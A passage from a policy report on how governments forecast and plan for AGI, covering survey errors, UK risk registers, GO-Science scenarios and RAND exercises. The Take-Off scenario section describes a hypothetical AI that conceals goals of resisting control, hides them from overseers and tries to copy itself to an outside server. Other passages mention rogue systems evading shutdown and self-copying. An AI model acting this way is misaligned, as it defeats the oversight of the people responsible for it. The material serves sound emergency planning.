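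A survey's organisers can also misreport what they asked. The Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel three scenarios for AI in 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each one in 2030 as the best match. It first presented the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios, and corrected its report after critics objected. The blogger titotal explained the problem in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. An expert who was certain that 2030 would fall halfway between two scenarios might answer 50 per cent for each, because the panel would split. Reporting those answers as probabilities would make the expert look completely uncertain about the pace of AI. The institute avoided this mistake in its AGI question, which asked for the probability that a majority will agree AGI exists. However, the panel runs for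 only three years, so it probably couldn't hold that vote in 2050.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Nobody can score forecasts of AGI until it arrives. One analysis of 95 predictions of AI timelines found that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed. It also found that forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they made the prediction. The AI Impacts surveys fit this pattern only partly. Respondents in 2016 thought AGI would have a 50 per cent chance of arriving within 45 years, while those in 2024 gave the same chance for 18 years, a fall of 27 years in only eight. The 2024 estimate is within the 15-to-25-year range, and the next few surveys should show whether estimates stay there.

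Shorter-term forecasts about AI can be checked against results, and many predicted slower progress than occurred. From 2021 Jacob Steinhardt tracked predictions of how AI would perform on tests such as MATH, a set of competition problems. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and the true score fell in the far tail of their distributions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked tournament participants when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The institute later reported that superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3 per cent chance and domain experts 8.6 per cent. In spring 2026 the institute's experts expected the longest METR time horizon at 80 per cent success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours while the survey was still open.

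Other forecasts were too fast. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* (2025), Elon Musk predicted in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. The dates the expert panel gave the following spring suggest that few members thought this had happened, though Musk gave no test to settle it. In the AI Futures Project's survey for 2025, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

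A government can learn little about whose AGI timeline is right by comparing forecasters' short-term records. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared participants in that survey who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The two groups did about equally well, and the second group's slight advantage was not statistically significant. People can agree on next year's test scores but disagree about what the scores mean, as do Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away.

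### Other reasons for caution

Benchmarks quickly become less useful. MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, appeared in 2020, when GPT-3 scored about 43 per cent. GPT-4 reached 86 per cent in 2023, and since then the leading models' scores have been too close together to distinguish them. Models may also have seen the questions in training. When researchers removed one of the possible answers from MMLU questions, GPT-4 guessed the missing text correctly 57 per cent of the time.

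Many forecasters also have a stake in the answer. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote them learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Company leaders, who have inside knowledge but also a reason to impress investors, tend to give the earliest dates. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) was written by a group that includes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and independent academics such as Yoshua Bengio. A government may get the best available knowledge from a group like this, but it cannot easily tell which of the group's judgements rest on evidence that outsiders could check. RAND's reviewers recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures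 they predict, which is hard to reconcile with letting those organisations' models write the draft.

A forecast can also change what it predicts. Gordon Moore's observation about the growth of computer chips became a target for the whole industry, because every firm knew it would fall behind if it missed it. An early date for AGI could likewise bring AGI closer by attracting money and talent, or delay it by frightening governments into restrictive rules. The effect would probably be stronger if the forecast came from a government.

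Sarma and colleagues still rate the general move towards earlier dates as a robust signal, because surveys, platforms and computing models have all shifted in the same direction. They also rate trends in computing power and investment as robust, but specific dates as weak. The methods are less independent than this suggests, because survey respondents, Metaculus users and modellers all react to the same new systems and read the same data from METR and Epoch AI. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* (2025) compares five groups of forecasters and concludes, more modestly, that every group has shortened its estimates, none is especially reliable, and together they neither establish nor rule out that AGI will arrive soon.

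### Scenarios or probabilities

RAND's reviewers recommend that officials use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than optimise plans around a single date. The reviewers would treat AGI the way defence planners treat a war over Taiwan or another attack on the scale of 11 September. Planners prepare for these events without first agreeing how likely either is. They look for situations that are plausible, would matter a great deal and would catch the state unprepared.

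They trace much of the disagreement about AGI to three questions, which could structure such scenarios: whether today's methods will be enough to reach AGI if developers keep adding computing power, how fast AI will improve once it can do AI research, and how quickly its abilities will spread through the economy. If improvement were fast and spread slow, for example, employment and productivity figures could look normal while companies made great advances internally. An official can learn more from forecasters' reasons than from their dates, because two forecasters who both give 2035 for AGI might still expect quite different futures.

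Bayesians would object that planners who refuse to use probabilities cannot set priorities. A government can imagine dozens of plausible disasters for which it is unprepared, but it has money to prepare for only some of them. A catastrophe with a 1 in 5 chance and one with a 1 in 10,000 chance may pass RAND's test equally well. Calling a scenario "plausible" is also a rough judgement of probability, and defence planners use likelihood, at least informally, when they decide which possible war to assign the most ships to.

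RAND's reviewers are right that a minister who knows an event has a 20 per cent chance still does not know whether any given policy would change that chance. They therefore want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how timelines would shift under different levels of investment or different diplomacy. But the objection still seems right about priorities, because the reviewers' case is strong against single dates and much weaker against probabilities. Suppose two forecasters both give 2045 as their median, but one puts a 5 per cent chance on AGI before 2032 and the other puts 25 per cent. A plan based on the median would be the same for both, even though a safeguard ready at the end of 2031 is five times as likely to come too late if the second forecaster is right.

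### Using the whole distribution

An official can therefore ask how likely AGI is to arrive before a particular programme is ready, rather than when it will arrive. Suppose a government is rebuilding its benefits system to support millions of people if they all lost their jobs at once. The new system will be ready at the end of 2036, or at the end of 2031 if ministers pay more.

1. *Choose a forecast of the right event.* The Forecasting Research Institute's definition suits this case, because it requires a system that employers can buy at a bearable price.
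2. *Remove the condition.* The experts' 25 per cent by 2039 applies only if AGI arrives this century. Multiplied by their 80 per cent, it becomes 20 per cent.
3. *Fill in the missing years.* The published figures do not give a probability for any year before 2039. If the chance rises in a straight line from zero at the end of 2026, it is about 8 per cent by the end of 2031 and 15 per cent by the end of 2036.
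4. *Compare the options.* Speeding up the programme cuts the chance of being late by nearly 8 percentage points. If being caught unready would cost £20 billion, the faster schedule is worth paying up to about £1.5 billion extra.
5. *Repeat the sum with a different forecast.* The AI Futures Project's participants gave a median of 2030. Suppose someone with that view puts the chance at 55 per cent by the end of 2031 and 75 per cent by the end of 2036. The faster schedule is now worth up to £4 billion.

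If the extra cost is £1 billion, ministers can approve it whichever forecast they believe. If it is £3 billion, they should know that their decision depends on which forecast they accept. Under the earlier forecast, AGI is more likely than not to arrive before even the faster system is ready, so a crude emergency payment that officials could set up within months may deserve money before either version of the rebuild.

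Assuming a straight line is the weakest step, since the experts might assign much more or much less of their 20 per cent to the next five years. A panel's median also doesn't show how far its members disagree. In 2025 the institute asked experts how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance at 81 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 30 per cent or less. Officials would do better to ask for the individual forecasts and repeat the calculation with several of them.

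The same forecast would be the wrong one for a security programme, because a company could have a dangerous system in-house long before it sold one at five times the cost of human labour, and a system could be dangerous without being AGI. A team protecting the power grid needs to know when AI could carry out a particular kind of attack. RAND's reviewers recommend forecasting tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away. If governments chose some of the questions, they would get forecasts of events that matter to their own programmes, and would find out within two years which forecasters had been right.

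## National risk registers and why AGI fits them badly

Many governments already keep a national risk register, a list of the threats the country faces, usually scored by likelihood and impact. Officials use it to decide which emergencies to plan for. Britain keeps a classified version, the National Security Risk Assessment, and a public one, the National Risk Register. The latest public edition appeared in July 2026 and contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, from heatwaves to an attack on a NATO ally (*A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register*, UK government, 2026).

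### How a risk gets its score

Each risk belongs to a government department, which describes it in a "reasonable worst-case scenario". The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) defines this as the worst plausible form of the risk, leaving out highly unlikely variations. Once officials agree on the scenario, the department enters its likelihood and impact in a Cabinet Office spreadsheet, according to an internal document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024).

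The likelihood is the chance that the scenario will happen at least once in the next five years. For malicious risks, such as terrorism and cyberattacks, the period is two years, because the government expects them to change faster. For impact, the department considers seven kinds of harm, including harm to people, economic damage and disruption to essential services. It scores each from 0 to 5 and combines the scores into one number.

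| Score | Likelihood within the period | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Suppose, to take an invented entry, that English ambulance services all come to use the same AI dispatch system.

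1. *Assign an owner.* The health department takes the risk.
2. *Write the scenario.* A faulty update sends ambulances to the wrong addresses across half of England for three days in January. The failure kills 150 people and costs £400 million. The department leaves out a version that lasts a month, because it considers that too unlikely.
3. *Score the likelihood.* Engineers put the chance at 0.6 per cent a year, which makes about 3 per cent over five years. The score is 3.
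4. *Score the impact.* The deaths and the cost each score 3, disruption to essential services scores 4, and environmental damage scores 0. The register gives no formula for combining the seven scores, but the 2026 guide indicates that the most severe consequences drive the result, so suppose the total is 4.
5. *Challenge the scores.* Experts from inside and outside government look for errors and gaps, and the scores get a confidence rating.
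6. *Compare.* The entry goes on a grid in the same box as coastal flooding, and the health department has to plan for it.

For a malicious risk, officials would estimate the likelihood from the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of their targets. The government puts accidents and attacks on one grid to allow "like-for-like comparison", but assessing accidents over five years and attacks over two undermines this. An event with a 0.4 per cent chance each year has a 2 per cent chance over five years and 0.8 per cent over two, so it scores 3 as an accident and 2 as an attack. An AI system that broke into a hospital's network without anyone telling it to would be hard to classify, and its score could depend on which category officials chose.

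### What the rules leave out

Mengesha and colleagues report that the British assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away and risks with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. Sam Hilton described the same two limits in an older version in his *Written evidence (RSK0092)* to a House of Lords committee, adding that officials had cut the horizon from five years to two in 2019.

The horizon has changed since then. In January 2023 a minister told the Lords that the main focus was on the next five years, according to Hansard's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023). The two-year limit now applies only to malicious risks. The published method no longer supports the second claim either, because neither the 2025 register nor the 2026 guide sets a floor of 1 in 100,000. The lowest likelihood band covers everything under 0.2 per cent, which over five years means anything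 rarer than about 1 in 2,500 a year. The classified assessment may still have a floor.

Neither rule would necessarily exclude AGI. On the straight-line assumption used earlier, forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts imply about an 8 per cent chance of AGI by the end of 2031. But a register needs the likelihood of a particular disaster, and the arrival of AGI is not in itself a disaster. Suppose one official accepts the 8 per cent and thinks that AGI, if it came, would have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within the five years. The combined chance is 0.08 per cent, which gets the lowest score. A colleague who puts those chances at 55 per cent and 20 per cent gets a combined chance of 11 per cent, which scores 4. The register shows uncertainty with lines on either side of each risk's position on the grid, and here they would cross four of the five columns.

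Another fault is that the impact scale stops at 5. Hilton calculated that COVID-19 would score 7 or 8 if the scale continued in the same pattern. An accident with a 3 per cent chance of killing 1,100 people and a catastrophe with a 0.1 per cent chance of killing 30 million both score 5 for impact. The accident scores higher for likelihood, so it looks like the greater danger, even though its expected toll is 33 deaths and the catastrophe's is 30,000. The cap may do little harm for rail crashes and storms, but much of the concern about superintelligence is about outcomes far beyond it.

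### Where Britain puts AI

The most important rule for AI is that the register covers only "acute" risks, meaning distinct events that call for an emergency response. "Chronic" risks are long-term problems that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life. The government removed chronic risks from the National Security Risk Assessment and now studies them separately. Its 2025 register listed AI as chronic, and the 2026 guide still does.

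AI does affect some of the acute entries. Departments must show how chronic risks, including AI, could worsen the emergencies they are responsible for. The UK government gives the example of AI making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. The 2026 edition also added entries for failure of digital services and disruption to data infrastructure.

The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 risks without scoring their likelihood, because the government believes probabilistic assessment works less well for long-lasting problems that affect whole systems. Officials instead reviewed the evidence, used scenarios and workshops to explore possible futures, and mapped which risks could interact. In one sample scenario, AI-designed ransomware makes attacks more frequent and severe, and firms cannot find enough skilled people to defend themselves.

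This is a more sensible way to think about AI than a single score, but it leads less directly to preparations. According to the UK government's resilience action plan, each risk in the National Security Risk Assessment has a lead department that plans for it, but the assessment no longer includes chronic risks. The analysis gives examples of measures against each risk, though these may not be current policy. The government plans another edition before the end of this Parliament, which could be as late as 2029.

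Some AI risks, such as a gradual loss of office jobs over fifteen years, fit the chronic category well. But if thieves stole a powerful model, or an AI system copied itself onto rented computers, the government might have only hours to respond. The 2025 register acknowledges that AI has both chronic and acute implications. In February 2026 Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, answered a parliamentary question about whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. In his answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), he pointed to a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which includes such scenarios, but did not promise an entry in the national register. Some officials are therefore thinking about sudden AI emergencies, but an entry in the department's register does not automatically bring the planning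 duty that comes with one in the national assessment. Mengesha and colleagues found that the government has not named a body to work out, across departments, what the state must be able to do in an AI crisis.

### What happened with pandemics

A register can rank a danger correctly and still lead to the wrong preparations. Mengesha and colleagues note that pandemic influenza topped the British register from 2008 to 2020. The 2017 edition listed emerging infectious diseases separately, with an estimate of up to 100 deaths. By January 2023 COVID-19 had killed some 211,000 people, according to Lord Arbuthnot, who had chaired the Lords committee on risk planning (Hansard, 2023).

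Hilton and a colleague, Caroline Baylon, had interviewed a dozen current and former civil servants, mostly before the pandemic. They found that the health department had planned specifically for the influenza scenario. Its strategy covered isolating the sick and possibly closing schools, but it included little else on slowing the spread and did not mention lockdowns. Isolating the sick does not stop people without symptoms from spreading a disease, as many did with COVID-19. Officials had also chosen an influenza scenario that was "reasonable for the NHS to plan for", so its severity reflected what the health service could handle as well as what a virus might do.

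The civil servants thought the 2017 estimates were justifiable on the evidence they had. Hilton disagrees, because academic papers available that year warned that other kinds of pandemic could kill millions. The government's explanation is that any new respiratory disease would have a lot in common with influenza, so a plan for one would mostly work for the other. This is partly true, since both fill hospital beds and keep staff at home, but the plan offered few options for dealing with their differences.

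The Inquiry concluded in its first module report, published in July 2024, that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It criticised the risk assessment on five grounds. Officials had relied too heavily on a single scenario, and had planned to cope with the effects of a disease rather than to prevent its spread. They had paid too little attention to how one risk can set off others, and had neglected long-term risks and their effect on vulnerable people. They had also failed to connect the assessment properly to strategy and plans. The Inquiry recommended moving away from single reasonable worst-case scenarios towards a wider range of scenarios.

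The government has made some of these changes. Its pandemic planning now covers all five routes of transmission, according to *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026), an implementation report. The 2026 register has an entry for "disease X", an unknown pathogen, with a likelihood of 5 to 25 per cent and the highest impact score. So a register can include a threat that nobody has identified, and officials could write a similar entry for an unknown AI failure. They would have less evidence to base it on than they have for disease X, where past pandemics give some idea of how often new diseases emerge and how many people they kill.

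A single entry for AGI could also repeat the influenza mistake. A government that planned only for an uncontrolled system in an American data centre might be unprepared for the theft of a model or for a rival state that threatened to use one.

### An assessment ordered by law

In December 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of the annual defence bill. The Act required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA, the federal emergency agency, to assess threats that could set back or end human civilisation. They had to include expert estimates covering the next 30 years and produce a new report every ten years.

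RAND produced the first assessment, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), which covers AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid and comet impacts. It concluded that global catastrophic risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade. It stressed that the risk from AI was very uncertain and that AI could make other dangers on the list worse.

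A 30-year horizon includes most of the AGI dates that forecasters give, and an assessment of this kind does not have to classify AI as chronic or acute. Congress can also hold officials to a legal duty more easily than to a policy that ministers may drop. Unlike the British system, however, a report on six hazards does not assign each one to a department that must keep its plans up to date. The ten-year cycle is also far too slow for AI, whose time horizons have grown so fast that much of what RAND could observe about it in 2024 was out of date within two years.

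### The case for keeping registers

Hilton, a critic of the British register, still approves of giving each risk to a department rather than planning for all of them centrally, and considers the British process very good by international standards. Common scales also let ministers compare the risk of a flood with that of a cyberattack. In principle, departments that use the same likelihood for the same event should be less likely to make the inconsistent spending choices that Bayesians warn about.

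In practice the discipline is weaker. Hilton's interviewees suggested that departments may exaggerate or play down risks to change their priority, and he found no central mechanism to make departments draw up adequate plans. The register has also tended to reflect recent events. Volcanic ash was added in 2012, after the Icelandic eruptions of 2010 and 2011, although records from the 1700s already showed the danger. But publishing the scores makes mistakes easier to find. The government had published the figure of 100 deaths, so critics could show how badly it had underestimated new diseases.

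Defenders can also say that a register was never meant to list every danger. The UK government describes its entries as a representative range, which it uses to prepare for consequences that many emergencies share. A hospital needs the same backup generator whether a storm or an AI system cuts the power. This is a good reason not to write an entry for every way AI could cause a blackout. It is less convincing for loss of control, because generators do not help officials find out whether a system has copied itself abroad, or decide who may order a data centre to shut down.

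### Proposed repairs

The House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) found the assessment biased against unlikely but severe risks, and warned that scores could create false confidence. The committee wanted the government to rely less on forecasting separate risks and more on general resilience. In March 2022 UK ministers agreed with the spirit of the report (*Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks*, 2022). They have since allowed updates to individual risks at any time, without a full new assessment.

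Other proposals would change the scoring itself. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy* called for a time horizon well beyond two years. Hilton wanted the government to publish the quality of the evidence behind each estimate and to start its analysis more often from the country's vulnerabilities, such as its dependence on a single payment system, rather than from particular threats. Mengesha and colleagues would rank the state's capabilities instead of the risks it faces, and think the government's National Capabilities Assessment, which tests its ability to respond to emergencies, would suit this work.

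A longer time horizon would probably do little for AGI, which may already fall within the present one. Britain could gain more by moving a few sudden AI emergencies from the science department's list into the national assessment, each with a lead department and several different scenarios. Likelihood would be hard to score, since a made-up number would look as reliable as the one for coastal flooding. Officials could publish a range, or leave the likelihood blank and give only the impact and the lead department. Either option would make the entries harder to rank, but the lead department would still have to write a plan.

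## Scenarios and exercises

A department planning for the theft of a powerful AI model, or for a system that has copied itself onto rented computers, first has to describe the event and the world in which it happens. A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future. Planners use scenarios to test their plans, not to predict. The "reasonable worst case" in the British register is a narrow kind of scenario, because it covers one emergency at the edge of what officials find plausible. A planning set contains several futures, some of which may be good.

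The hypothetical theft of a leading AI model shows how scenarios differ from forecasts, worst cases and exercises. A forecaster might put the chance of such a theft by 2030 at 10 per cent. In a worst case, a hostile intelligence service might steal the model and use it within days to shut down hospitals. A scenario might describe a 2030 in which several countries hold stolen models, and explain how that has changed prices, alliances and the behaviour of AI companies. In an exercise, officials might act out the morning the theft is discovered and have to agree by noon what to tell the prime minister.

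### How Britain built its first set

*AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) describes how the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) developed five scenarios in 2023 with advice from more than 70 experts. The team worked fast to have them ready for the AI Safety Summit that November, and warned that it might have missed some evidence.

1. *Find the uncertainties.* Research and workshops produced 27 questions that were important to the future of AI and hard to answer. The team grouped them into five "critical uncertainties": how capable AI would become, who would own it and have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how far countries would cooperate.
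2. *Choose two extremes for each.* For access, one extreme was control by big technology companies, and the other was a world of start-ups and open-source models.
3. *Combine them.* Two outcomes for each of five uncertainties make 2⁵, or 32, possible futures.
4. *Check for consistency.* The team compared every outcome with every other and removed combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent. This left 13.
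5. *Vote.* Experts voted to help pick five that were diverse and interesting.
6. *Write the stories.* The team put back the detail that the two extremes had left out.

The consistency check removed 19 futures, more than twice as many as the vote. If the team decides, for example, that very capable AI is incompatible with little use of AI, that one judgement removes eight of the 32 futures, because the other three uncertainties can each still turn out either way. Four such judgements can be enough to reduce the number to 13. A few opinions about which outcomes are compatible may therefore determine which futures ministers read about.

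### The 2026 revision

In June 2026 GO-Science rewrote all its scenarios. It made labour displacement a sixth uncertainty, because how widely people use AI is separate from how many jobs it replaces. It also scored each uncertainty from 1 to 5. The new scenarios follow three trajectories. If progress slows, AI in 2030 outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. If progress continues at its present rate, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. If progress takes off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to superintelligence.

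| | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress | Slows | Slows | Continues | Continues | Takes off |
| AI capability | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Access to AI | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Security | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Adoption | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Labour displacement | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

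A score of 1 means the lowest plausible outcome for 2030. Even a capability score of 1 means AI systems are much more capable than today's, and an adoption score of 1 means people still use them widely. A high score is good for security, but a high score for labour displacement is bad for workers.

An annex compares the new scores with those of the first edition, and some of the changes are large. The story that became Take-Off went from 4 to 1 for safety after GO-Science merged it with another story and decided the lower score suited its themes better. A story called "AI Wild West" became Open Frontier and went from 3 to 1 for capability, so that it would show a slowdown. These changes reflect choices about what each story should cover, so they don't indicate a trend between editions. The scores are also slightly inconsistent, since Slow Burn gets 3 for access in its own narrative and 2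 in the annex.

### Slow Burn and Take-Off

Slow Burn and Take-Off are furthest apart on AI capability, where they score 1 and 5. In Slow Burn, limits on computing power, good data and current designs slow progress after 2028. AI writes nearly all code, but people remain better at strategy, negotiation and most open-ended work. In Take-Off, automated AI research sets off rapid recursive self-improvement, and from 2029 the leading systems do decades' worth of scientific work in years.

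Slow Burn and Take-Off have similar access scores, 3 and 2, but the two worlds are quite different. In Slow Burn, AI companies compete on price after a market correction, so most people can afford good systems. In Take-Off, the leading American companies have merged into a partnership with the US government, and at first only the partnership can use the best systems. Britain and other close allies get limited access several months later, and the public waits several months more.

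In Slow Burn, employers use AI cautiously (1 for adoption) because of legal worries, unreliable systems and public hostility, and job losses fall mainly on junior staff (1 for displacement). In Take-Off, an arms race and economic pressure push AI into critical systems and most businesses (4 for adoption). Unemployment rises above recession levels (5 for displacement), even though the economy grows as fast as it did in the post-war boom. Cooperation is rated 3 in Slow Burn, where there are trade disputes and cyberattacks, and 1 in Take-Off, where rivalry is as tense as it was in the Cold War.

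Slow Burn scores 4 for security and Take-Off scores 1. In Slow Burn, AI agents sometimes delete people's files or are tricked by attackers, but defences generally keep up. In Take-Off, people have lost control of the leading system without knowing it, which required several things to go wrong together. During training, the system acquired goals of resisting control and gaining influence, which its makers did not intend and have not noticed. It conceals these goals so well that incidents look isolated and repairs seem to work, and nobody can check its internal reasoning. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but the people in charge dismiss such worries because they fear losing the race. They have given it control of critical systems, and the staff who nominally approve its decisions mostly accept recommendations they barely understand.

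In Take-Off, loss of control has not led to a catastrophe by 2030. GO-Science includes devastating harm only as a possibility in its outlook to 2040. An official who tests an emergency plan against this scenario therefore has to ask what would trigger the plan, since the economy is booming and nothing has obviously failed. Loss of control is easier to notice in Open Frontier, although AI is much weaker there. Rogue systems gather resources, evade shutdown and cause service outages. Disconnecting infected networks might help in that scenario, but nobody in Take-Off would see a reason to order it.

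The set also lacks a scenario in which AI is very capable but little used. Wherever AI capability scores 3 or more, adoption scores at least 4. GO-Science acknowledges that such a future could occur if companies restrict access or if laws and habits hinder adoption. Security officials have good reason to study this future, but they would have to write the scenario themselves.

### Leaving out likelihoods

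GO-Science left likelihoods out of its scenarios, so the defence and education ministries can disagree completely about the chance of Take-Off and still test their plans against the same scenarios. Officials are also less likely to skip a scenario because someone has labelled it improbable.

Officials who treat all the scenarios alike are still giving them weights, and those weights depend on how the writers divided up the scenarios. In the 2023 set, two of the five scenarios covered advanced AI that pursues goals its operators did not intend. GO-Science merged them in 2026 because they overlapped. An official who weighted every scenario equally would have cut the weight on this danger from 40 to 20 per cent, although nobody had found that it was less likely.

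A department can also drop some of the scenarios. When Britain's health department adapted the set, it used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It assumed that AI would be highly capable, because it thought the important question for health was how the country would use advanced AI, rather than whether such AI would exist. This in effect gave both slow futures a probability of zero. The department would learn a good deal about hospitals under pressure from rapid change, but it would not learn what happens to a hospital that cuts its staff in expectation of AI that then arrives ten years late.

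GO-Science could keep numbers out of its scenarios and still ask each department to write down which scenarios it gave the most weight, and why. Colleagues could then challenge those weights, as Bayesians want, without first agreeing on them.

### Leaving out British policy

Neither set includes new UK government policy, a design GO-Science calls "policy off" in the 2023 edition. This makes sense because a team cannot find out whether a new AI law is needed by using a scenario that already contains it. Teams can also test two rival proposals under the same conditions.

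The scenarios are probably too pessimistic. Most of the experts the office consulted in 2023 thought a good outcome would require government action, so the team deliberately left out largely benign futures. The team also called it "implausible" that the government would do nothing before 2030. A finance ministry can reasonably treat the damage in these scenarios as the result of government inaction, but it would be a mistake to include that damage in a budget forecast.

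The rule is also hard to follow. GO-Science added the Augmented Growth scenario in 2026 to give a more balanced picture. In it, the European Union and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain, have agreed on shared safety standards for AI, so British ministers must have played some part. A team using the scenario to test a proposal for international standards would find that much of what it proposed had already been done.

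### How officials can use the set

GO-Science recommends three methods. In backcasting, officials choose the future they want and work backwards from 2030 to find the steps that would lead there. In stress testing, they test a plan against all five scenarios and note where it fails. In the third method, they add a shock, such as a failed policy, a trend that stops or an unexpected event. For example, a system of safety checks might break down because nobody can evaluate a general AI system across all its possible uses.

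Suppose the health department wants to sign a ten-year contract with an American company for AI that answers patients' calls, and to close its call centres. In Slow Burn, the AI still occasionally needs people to step in, and if the supplier is a start-up, it may go bankrupt in the market correction of 2028. In Open Frontier, the department is locked into a high price while cheap alternatives appear, and frequent cyberattacks interrupt the service. In Augmented Growth, the AI works well, but there is too little computing power to meet demand. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate the market, and access to the best systems may depend on Britain's relations with Washington. In Take-Off, the company's newest systems may have goals that nobody knows about. A shorter contract and a small call centre in reserve would help in nearly all of these futures, and the team could discover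 this without deciding which future to expect.

The real health department extended its three scenarios further into the future and examined how each would affect patients, staff, the health and care systems, and equity. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI industry, analysed the anonymised transcripts for common themes, and revised the scenarios. Tailoring the scenarios to health care is sensible, because a story about "the economy" gives a hospital manager little to plan for. But the people who choose the scenarios now work in the same department as the people whose plans are being tested, and they may prefer futures in which the department's plans do well.

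### The OECD's trajectories and a Canadian workshop

The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) is narrower in scope. It describes four trajectories, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The OECD rules out none of them and offers them as a baseline from which others can work out the effects, whereas the British scenarios include jobs, alliances and public opinion from the start. None of the British scenarios resembles a stall, because even the lowest capability score in the set requires substantial progress. A department that wanted to know whether its AI spending would pay off with roughly today's systems would need the OECD's trajectories or a scenario of its own.

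In March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian research organisation, and Canada's Privy Council Office held a one-day workshop in Ottawa for about 30 people, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry. Participants discussed possible futures rather than acting out a crisis. As *AI National Security Scenarios* explains, the scenarios combined five rates of AI progress with two possibilities for control (people can reliably control AI, or they cannot) and three for competition (many leading developers, two or one). Five of the 30 possible combinations were selected.

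- In *AI Stall*, AI barely improves but becomes more reliable, and people use it widely.
- In *Precarious Precipice*, AI is close to AGI, and nobody knows whether a breakthrough is coming.
- In *Hypercompetition*, two or more countries or companies control superintelligent systems.
- In *Hyperpower*, only one does.
- In *Rogue Superintelligence*, nobody controls them.

Three of the five scenarios include superintelligence by 2030. The organisers favoured extreme futures because these are harder to deal with and governments tend to neglect them. They left out a future in which AI stays at the level of AGI because they expected superintelligence to follow almost at once, which many forecasters would dispute. They included controllable superintelligence, even though they thought human control very unlikely, because some companies and policymakers are counting on it.

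The workshop's main finding is that governments must prepare for the full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. The scenarios alone cannot support this, because the organisers chose extreme futures beforehand. Their better argument is that, given the stakes, even a 5 per cent chance of AGI or superintelligence within that time would make it irresponsible not to plan. This argument depends on the probability, so anyone who accepts it needs some reason to think the chance is not as low as 5 in a million.

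### RAND's exercises

RAND's series of exercises, Day After AGI, tries to put players under pressure that a written scenario does not create. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) argues that the effects of AGI could be so large, and are so hard to foresee, that the US government will probably make much of its policy in response to crises. It can still prepare if it learns beforehand what its officials would need. RAND therefore records what the players try to find out, what they wish the government could do, and which response plans they wish already existed.

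Each exercise lasts two hours and requires no preparation from participants, so RAND can repeat it with many groups. It chooses 10 to 16 people for their careers and knowledge. Some groups play the president's senior security advisers, with a facilitator as the National Security Advisor, while others speak as themselves. An expert briefs them on a crisis, and they discuss the options and recommend to the president how to respond. In a second turn, they receive new information. RAND writes the scenario in advance, so the players react to events but have little chance to see where their own choices would have led.

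*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. At RAND's usual group size, six runs would involve 60 to 96 players. US intelligence first told the players that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked the government for direct support.

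The players disagreed about how to respond. They often recommended more investment and looser energy rules to help American companies, and some suggested giving the companies sensitive or even classified data. Those who thought falling behind China was the main danger wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's. Players who worried more about threats to humanity were prepared to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. Those who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

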